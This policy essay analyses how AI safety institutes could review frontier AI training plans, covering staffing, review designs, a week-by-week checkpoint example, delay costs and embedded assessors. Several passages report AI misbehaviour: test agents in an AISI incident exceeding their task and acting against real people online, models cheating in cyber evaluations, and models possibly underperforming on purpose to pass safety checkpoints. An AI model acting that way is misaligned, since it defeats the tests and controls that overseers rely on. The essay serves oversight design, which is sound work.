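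Using models as reviewers carries another risk. An institute that used GPT-6 Astra to review the training plan for that model's successor could have trouble telling an accidental mistake from deliberate underperformance, which even OpenAI may miss.

### How many reviewers would it take?

The number of reviewers depends on how many plans companies submit and how long each one takes. Both inputs are guesses, since no institute has done this. Assume 30 plans a year, such as five large runs at each of six companies. Assume also that each plan takes 24 person-weeks, which could mean four people working for six weeks. They might divide the time like this:

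| Work on one plan | Assumed person-weeks |
|---|---|
| Computing power, scaling forecasts and repeating some small runs | 7 |
| Training methods and a sample of reinforcement learning environments | 6 |
| Security of the weights | 4 |
| Data | 3 |
| Checkpoint tests, stopping conditions and internal use | 2 |
| Questions to the company and a written opinion | 2 |
| Total | 24 |

Thirty plans would then take 30 × 24 = 720 person-weeks. A full-time employee works about 44 weeks a year after holidays and training, so the institute would need 720 ÷ 44, or about 16 reviewers. That is roughly a sixth of AISI's technical staff and would be a large part of a team the size of CAISI.

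This total covers only the review before the run. If following each run through its checkpoints took another eight person-weeks, the total would rise to about 22 people. Assessors already embedded in the companies could perhaps do some of that work.

Sixteen reviewers on AISI's top salary would cost about £2.7 million a year including pensions, less than 5% of its £60 million budget. Even paying each of them £1 million would cost around £16 million, just over a quarter of the budget. AISI could therefore afford to compete with the companies for a small team. Civil service pay rules are the bigger obstacle, because they don't allow such salaries. Paying a few reviewers seven times as much as their colleagues would also cause trouble inside AISI.

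The workload grows quickly if smaller runs count too, and what counts as one run is disputed. A rule that covered each substantial round of post-training might produce 250 reviews a year. At 24 person-weeks each, those would need about 136 reviewers, more than AISI's published count of technical staff. Spending that long on a small update would make no sense, though, and at four person-weeks each, 250 reviews would need about 23 people.

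The pace of releases in 2026 suggests that 30 plans a year is a low estimate. In September, OpenAI released three models and Anthropic two, counting Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as one. At that rate, the two companies would release 60 a year. September was probably busier than average, and some of these models may share a base model, but the count also leaves out models that companies don't release, including three in Anthropic's loss data.

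Plans would also arrive in bunches. Five at once would mean 120 person-weeks of work, which would take 16 reviewers seven and a half weeks if they did nothing else. To avoid that delay, an institute would have to keep spare staff or turn some plans away.

AISI's experts also have other work. On 30 November the prime minister offered their help to other countries and to AI companies, and promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff AISI's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. They want AISI to avoid work that others can do, such as funding research. Reviewing training plans would be a better use of its staff than funding research, but only if ministers let AISI drop something else.

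### How AISI handled a risk of its own

In late July 2026, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations online. The incident is useful evidence because AISI's testers had to judge in advance what a powerful model might do and whether the precautions were good enough, much as a reviewer of training plans would.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how testers gave seven models a hacking challenge in a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, the testers left the internet connected and switched off the developers' misuse filters, which was common practice among evaluators. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond its task. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, thanks to alert members of the public.

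The behaviour started on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not spot the unusual traffic until the morning of 28 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it caught the problem through general network security. Within an hour of spotting the traffic, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also stopped related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

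Some tasks also had faulty instructions, which led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were fine, so the faulty instructions were only part of the explanation.

The most worrying admission for a would-be reviewer of plans is that AISI's staff had judged the internet connection an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". They had good reason to revisit it, because AISI's own researchers had shown that agents look for routes their testers did not intend. In April, an agent in one of AISI's closed test environments had worked out which organisation was running it. On 21 July, four days before the trouble began, AISI published its finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

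A reviewer should object to a company's plan that has open internet access, no live monitoring and no date for reconsidering old assumptions. These faults are all visible before a run starts. AISI missed them in its own plans, although people often spot flaws more easily in someone else's. The obvious remedy is an outside check, and AISI said it intended to ask METR for an independent review.

AISI also changed how it tests. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. AISI said it was adding live monitoring that can block an agent and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also said it was reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra for the same kind of misconduct, this time in simulations, and found that the model misbehaved more often than earlier OpenAI models.

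AISI restarted the paused testing in October, apparently before finishing its security work. Its 1 October update covered both the changes it had made and the work that remained. Restarting then is defensible, since a longer pause would have left more new models untested. A company whose checkpoint has failed a safety test faces much the same choice, under pressure from a close competitor.

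## How a review of training plans could be organised

A well-staffed institute would still need rules on who submits a training plan, who decides and what happens after an objection. Four arrangements look plausible, and they give the institute very different amounts of power.

| Design | Who submits | Who judges | Who decides | After an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential notice | Company, usually by choice | Institute | Company | The run can go ahead |
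| Advice to a regulator | Company, by law | Institute | Regulator or minister | The regulator can order changes or forbid the run |
| Licence | Company, as an applicant | Licensing body | Licensing body | Training is illegal until the company gets a licence |
| Staged review | Company, by law, at each stage | Institute and other testers | Regulator | The run stops at the checkpoint until the company fixes the problem |

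### A confidential notice

In the lightest arrangement, a company would send its plan to an institute a few weeks before the training run. Reviewers would ask questions and send comments, and the company would decide whether to act on them. If it ignored a serious objection, the reviewers could at most warn ministers.

In 2024 Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed something similar in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, in which developers would report safety-critical information to governments and others. The unfinished US rule from the same year would have made notice compulsory but given officials no power over the run. A voluntary version needs no new law, so AISI or CAISI could add it to an existing agreement as soon as a company is willing.

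Even with no power to enforce their comments, reviewers would learn what an ordinary training plan looks like, which few people at either institute seem to know. They would also build up a record of forecasts to compare with finished models. Any later regulator would need both that knowledge and that record.

The institute could reduce the risk of leaks by not holding companies' training plans at all. An office that held every leading company's plans would attract foreign spies, and one careless employee could give away years of research. Instead, reviewers could read each plan on the company's computers and repeat small runs on its chips. They would take away only their notes and a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor could later use the hash to confirm that the plan on the company's server was the one the reviewers had read. Reviewers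 would still remember what they saw, so companies would probably insist that they not join a competitor for a year or two.

### Advice to a regulator

An institute could instead act as technical adviser to a regulator. The law would require the company to submit its plan, the institute would write an opinion, and the regulator would approve the run, order changes or forbid it. The company could appeal to a court or tribunal.

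Mingyan Liu's October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists divides the work this way, but it covers finished models. It is based on FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants government to have the final say. It lists the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims as a separate gap.

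Leaving decisions to a regulator would suit AISI, whose founders never wanted it to make decisions about release. AISI's testers could stay on reasonable terms with companies, and the regulator could openly weigh the drawbacks of a delay. If AISI made the decisions itself, its technical staff might feel they had to soften their findings to account for those drawbacks.

A regulator can ignore the institute's advice, as the Atomic Energy Commission ignored its safety committee's doubts about the Fermi 1 reactor. Congress responded in 1957 by giving that committee a basis in law and making its reports public. A law on training plans could likewise make the institute's conclusions public, with trade secrets removed, and require the regulator to explain any decision that went against them.

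### A licence

Under a licensing system, a body's staff would examine the training plan, and the head of the same body would grant or refuse permission for the run. A company that was refused would have to change the plan, appeal or give up the run.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) included licensing among the options for governments. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024) said that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, which clearly includes training. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 proposals to the US Senate concentrated on release. Developers would have to prove that a system was suitable, and government or government-accredited auditors could prohibit its release. The MONITOR Act also licenses release.

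That burden of proof is hard to apply to training plans, because before a run the developer has only forecasts to show. A strict body would have to refuse nearly every ambitious run. In most cases, reviewers would probably be lenient and approve the run on trust, because the company would present a detailed argument and their own doubts would often be vague.

A good objection is that reviewers might rubber-stamp the plans. If a body approved all 30 plans it reviewed, nobody could tell from the record whether the plans were good or the reviewers were weak. Publishing the number of plans that companies had to change would help a bit. A better check would be for a separate team to write fake plans, each with a known fault, and mix them in with the real ones. Congress or Parliament should be told if reviewers missed half the faults.

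A deadline like the one in drug regulation could limit delay. In the United States, a company can generally start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold. The deadline protects companies from endless review, but an overloaded regulator can end up approving applications by default. Drug companies also have to submit results from animal or other laboratory tests. The nearest equivalent in AI is results from small training runs, which are weaker evidence because a dangerous ability may appear only at full size.

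### Staged review

Drug regulators keep reviewing a drug after the first application. Trials begin with a few people and grow if the results are acceptable. A staged review of AI training would work similarly, with a short check of the plan followed by binding tests at checkpoints. If a checkpoint failed an agreed test, the run would have to stop, and the regulator, advised by the institute, would decide when it could restart.

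*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Toby Shevlane and colleagues, 2023) recommended testing smaller models before scaling up, then repeating the tests during training. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would put federal examiners inside companies to review safeguards "as models are built". Government agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with stronger safeguards for each higher level. The draft SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside companies.

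The company could submit its evidence as a safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues use the term for a document in which a developer sets out its reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular deployment of a system would be safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends the idea to training and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

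OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. That caution seems right, and it is also a reason to spread the judgement over several checkpoints, when there is a model to test. The same checkpoints could be used to enforce a perplexity limit, if companies ever agreed on one.

### One plan, week by week

A hypothetical company with 100,000 chips wants to pre-train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 25 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, this takes 6 × (1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × (2.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If each chip runs as fast as in the earlier example, the cluster delivers 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a second and pre-training takes just under ten weeks. The company then spends four weeks on reinforcement learning.

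The company and the reviewers agree on a hacking test with 100 tasks. The company forecasts that the finished model will complete between 45 and 65 of them. Under the plan, the run must stop if a checkpoint completes 60.

| Week | Training | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chips are busy with other jobs | The company submits its plan, forecast and small runs |
| 2 | The same | Four reviewers repeat two small runs and find that nobody is responsible for stopping the main one |
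| 3 | The same | The company names someone, and the regulator lets pre-training begin |
| 4–8 | First half of pre-training | No set work |
| 9 | Pre-training continues | Testers examine a copy from week 8, which completes 22 tasks |
| 10–13 | Second half of pre-training | The company strengthens protection of the weights |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning waits | The model completes 38 tasks, and the regulator lets the next stage begin |
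| 15–16 | First half of reinforcement learning | The company monitors the agents live |
| 17 | Run waits for tests | The model completes 61 tasks, so the run has to stop |
| 18 | Run stopped | The company tightens the model's network access, and testers try to get around the new limits |
| 19–20 | Second half of reinforcement learning | The regulator has allowed a restart under the new limits |
| 21 | Training is over | Testers examine the finished model before staff start using it, and compare it with the forecast |

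The approval in week 3 means only that the reviewers found no fault in the plan serious enough to stop the run. Because the forecast range included 60, they assumed the model would cross that threshold and asked for stronger security by week 13. Because of that preparation, the stop in week 17 lasts only until the end of week 18. Had the company forecast 30 to 50 tasks, a score of 61 would have cast doubt on its other forecasts too, and the regulator could reasonably have kept the run stopped for longer.

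The four reviewers spend a total of eight weeks on the plan, or 32 person-weeks. This equals the earlier estimate for a plan review with follow-up, but less of the work happens before the run and more during it.

Even if everyone follows the rules, a model might deliberately underperform in week 17, complete only 50 tasks and be allowed to continue training. Binding tests therefore depend on testers noticing deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI has admitted that it probably can't do so reliably for Astra.

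### What a delay costs

If 100,000 chips cost $3 an hour each, the cluster costs $7.2 million a day, and 30 idle days would cost $216 million. In the example, the run is delayed by three weeks in total, which would cost about $151 million if the chips sat idle throughout.

But the chips would rarely have to sit idle. When OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026, it continued smaller training runs and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If the replacement work is worth 80% as much as the main run, a 30-day wait costs about $43 million, and the three weeks in the example cost about $30 million. The initial check costs almost nothing if the company submits its plan while the chips are finishing other work. An unexpected stop costs more because the engineers may have nothing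 ready to run, so it would make sense to include fallback work in the plan.

Chip costs leave out the competitive disadvantage of finishing later, which may be growing. METR estimated in November that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. If the central estimate is right, a developer that delays by a month now loses as much progress as it would have lost in two months during that earlier period.

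A law that covered every American frontier company would not put any of them behind a domestic rival, so opponents of review worry most about rivals abroad. A Chinese developer would not wait for an American regulator, and a three-week delay could matter if the race is close. But review could also help protect an American lead, because the reviewers would check the security of the weights, and a foreign thief who copied the finished model could wipe out a lead of many months. The objection about delay is much more convincing against a licence with no deadline than against a staged review that mostly runs alongside the training.

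### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors come closest to a working model of this kind of access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment. Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions.

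METR's first report from inside Anthropic, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research, gives an idea of the effort involved. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The work took at least 27 person-weeks for one question at one company, so the earlier assumption of 24 person-weeks for a full plan review looks about right, or a little low.

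The assessors could also examine more of the training process. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's September pledge that embedded evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. This is about as close as a company has come to inviting outsiders to judge how it trains, but Amodei did not promise to show them a plan before each run or to wait for their answer.

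OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A short delay does little harm when the model is finished, but a warning about a training plan would lose much of its value if it came out after the run had begun.

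The first big argument has been over redactions. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

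On 30 November, Liam Byrne complained to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had redacted a lot of an evaluator's evidence, and asked whether AI companies would really accept outside checks (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham answered that he had been talking to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought intervention was needed. He did not address the redactions.

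Anthropic's reason is fair, but it would apply to almost everything important in a training plan. The public would get a verdict with most of the reasoning redacted. A government reviewer could at least show the full evidence to a minister, a judge or a group of MPs meeting in private.

Companies could also capture their reviewers. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside.

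METR's later work partly answers this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A merely polite evaluator would have left that out. Gyges's point about power still holds, because METR can only publish its disagreement.

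### Could officials hold these posts?

GovAI, an AI governance research group, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* in September 2026. In it, Jacob Charnock and colleagues argue that embedding assessors in a company allows deeper and more flexible study of risks that depend on its internal systems and practices. Outsiders can hardly judge a training plan, so there is a strong case for giving institute staff similar posts.

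Governments already station staff inside companies in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants and rotates them so they don't become too close to the plants' staff. The Pentagon places its own people in contractors' factories. But government inspectors can still be captured by the companies they oversee. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks before the financial crisis, and he found that its examiners had been too deferential.

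CAISI staff could take such posts today if a company agreed. They would have access to classified information that METR lacks. But they would probably be less free to speak than METR, since the White House has stopped CAISI from publishing its research. Companies might also hesitate to host staff from the department that controls exports.

AISI would find it easiest to post reviewers at Google DeepMind, because the company is based in London. Posting British officials inside American companies in California would depend on the White House, which objected in September even to AISI testing finished models first. The White House might find a joint team with CAISI more acceptable. Limiting postings to a year or two would reduce the risk of capture by the company, but reviewers would often leave just as they had got to know its systems.

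### Burnham's four principles

On 29 November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about AI companies using AI to build their next models. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports their warning that nobody has reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. If they are right, the decision to train such a system matters more, because the developer may not be able to control it.

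The letter also describes how the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone used to double every eight months but, by February, was doubling in under five (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). The strongest models since then are improving even faster. Even if the length doubled only every five months, it would grow by about 90% during the 20 weeks between the submission of the invented plan and the end of its training, so a threshold that looked sensible in week 1 might need changing by week 17.

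Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee the next day and set out four principles:

- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

He added that the independent experts could work inside the AI companies. He hopes to turn the principles into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

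None of the principles mentions training plans. The second could cover them if being open about risks includes sharing forecasts, and the third could if managing risks includes decisions made before a run. But a company could claim to meet both by letting outsiders test its finished models, much as it does now.

AISI's new standards are a more promising route. Details are due before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. AISI's October guidance already focused on the development stage, so a standard could set out what a developer should write down before a large run, which tests it should schedule and who outside the company should read the plan. The standard would be voluntary, but it would give reviewers an agreed description of a good plan, which they now lack.

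### The case for resilience instead

Some people would put the effort into societal resilience instead. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026 by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, calls it the most neglected defence against AI risks. For cyberattacks, resilience means fixing vulnerable computers and making sure essential services can recover quickly, whichever model an attacker uses.

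November's events in Britain support them. A cyberattack took services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined. A review of American training plans would stop few attackers, because they can use foreign or open-weight models.

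Still, better defences take time to build, and reviewing a training plan can give officials some of that time. In the invented example, they learn in week 1 that a model due in week 20 may complete 65 out of 100 hacking tasks. They could use those months to warn hospitals and software companies, without naming the developer. Testing the finished model before deployment would give them a much better estimate, but only a few weeks to act on it.

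A small review team would also take little money away from resilience, but skilled people are scarcer than money. Someone who can spot a flaw in a plan for training AI agents could instead help a hospital defend itself against such agents.
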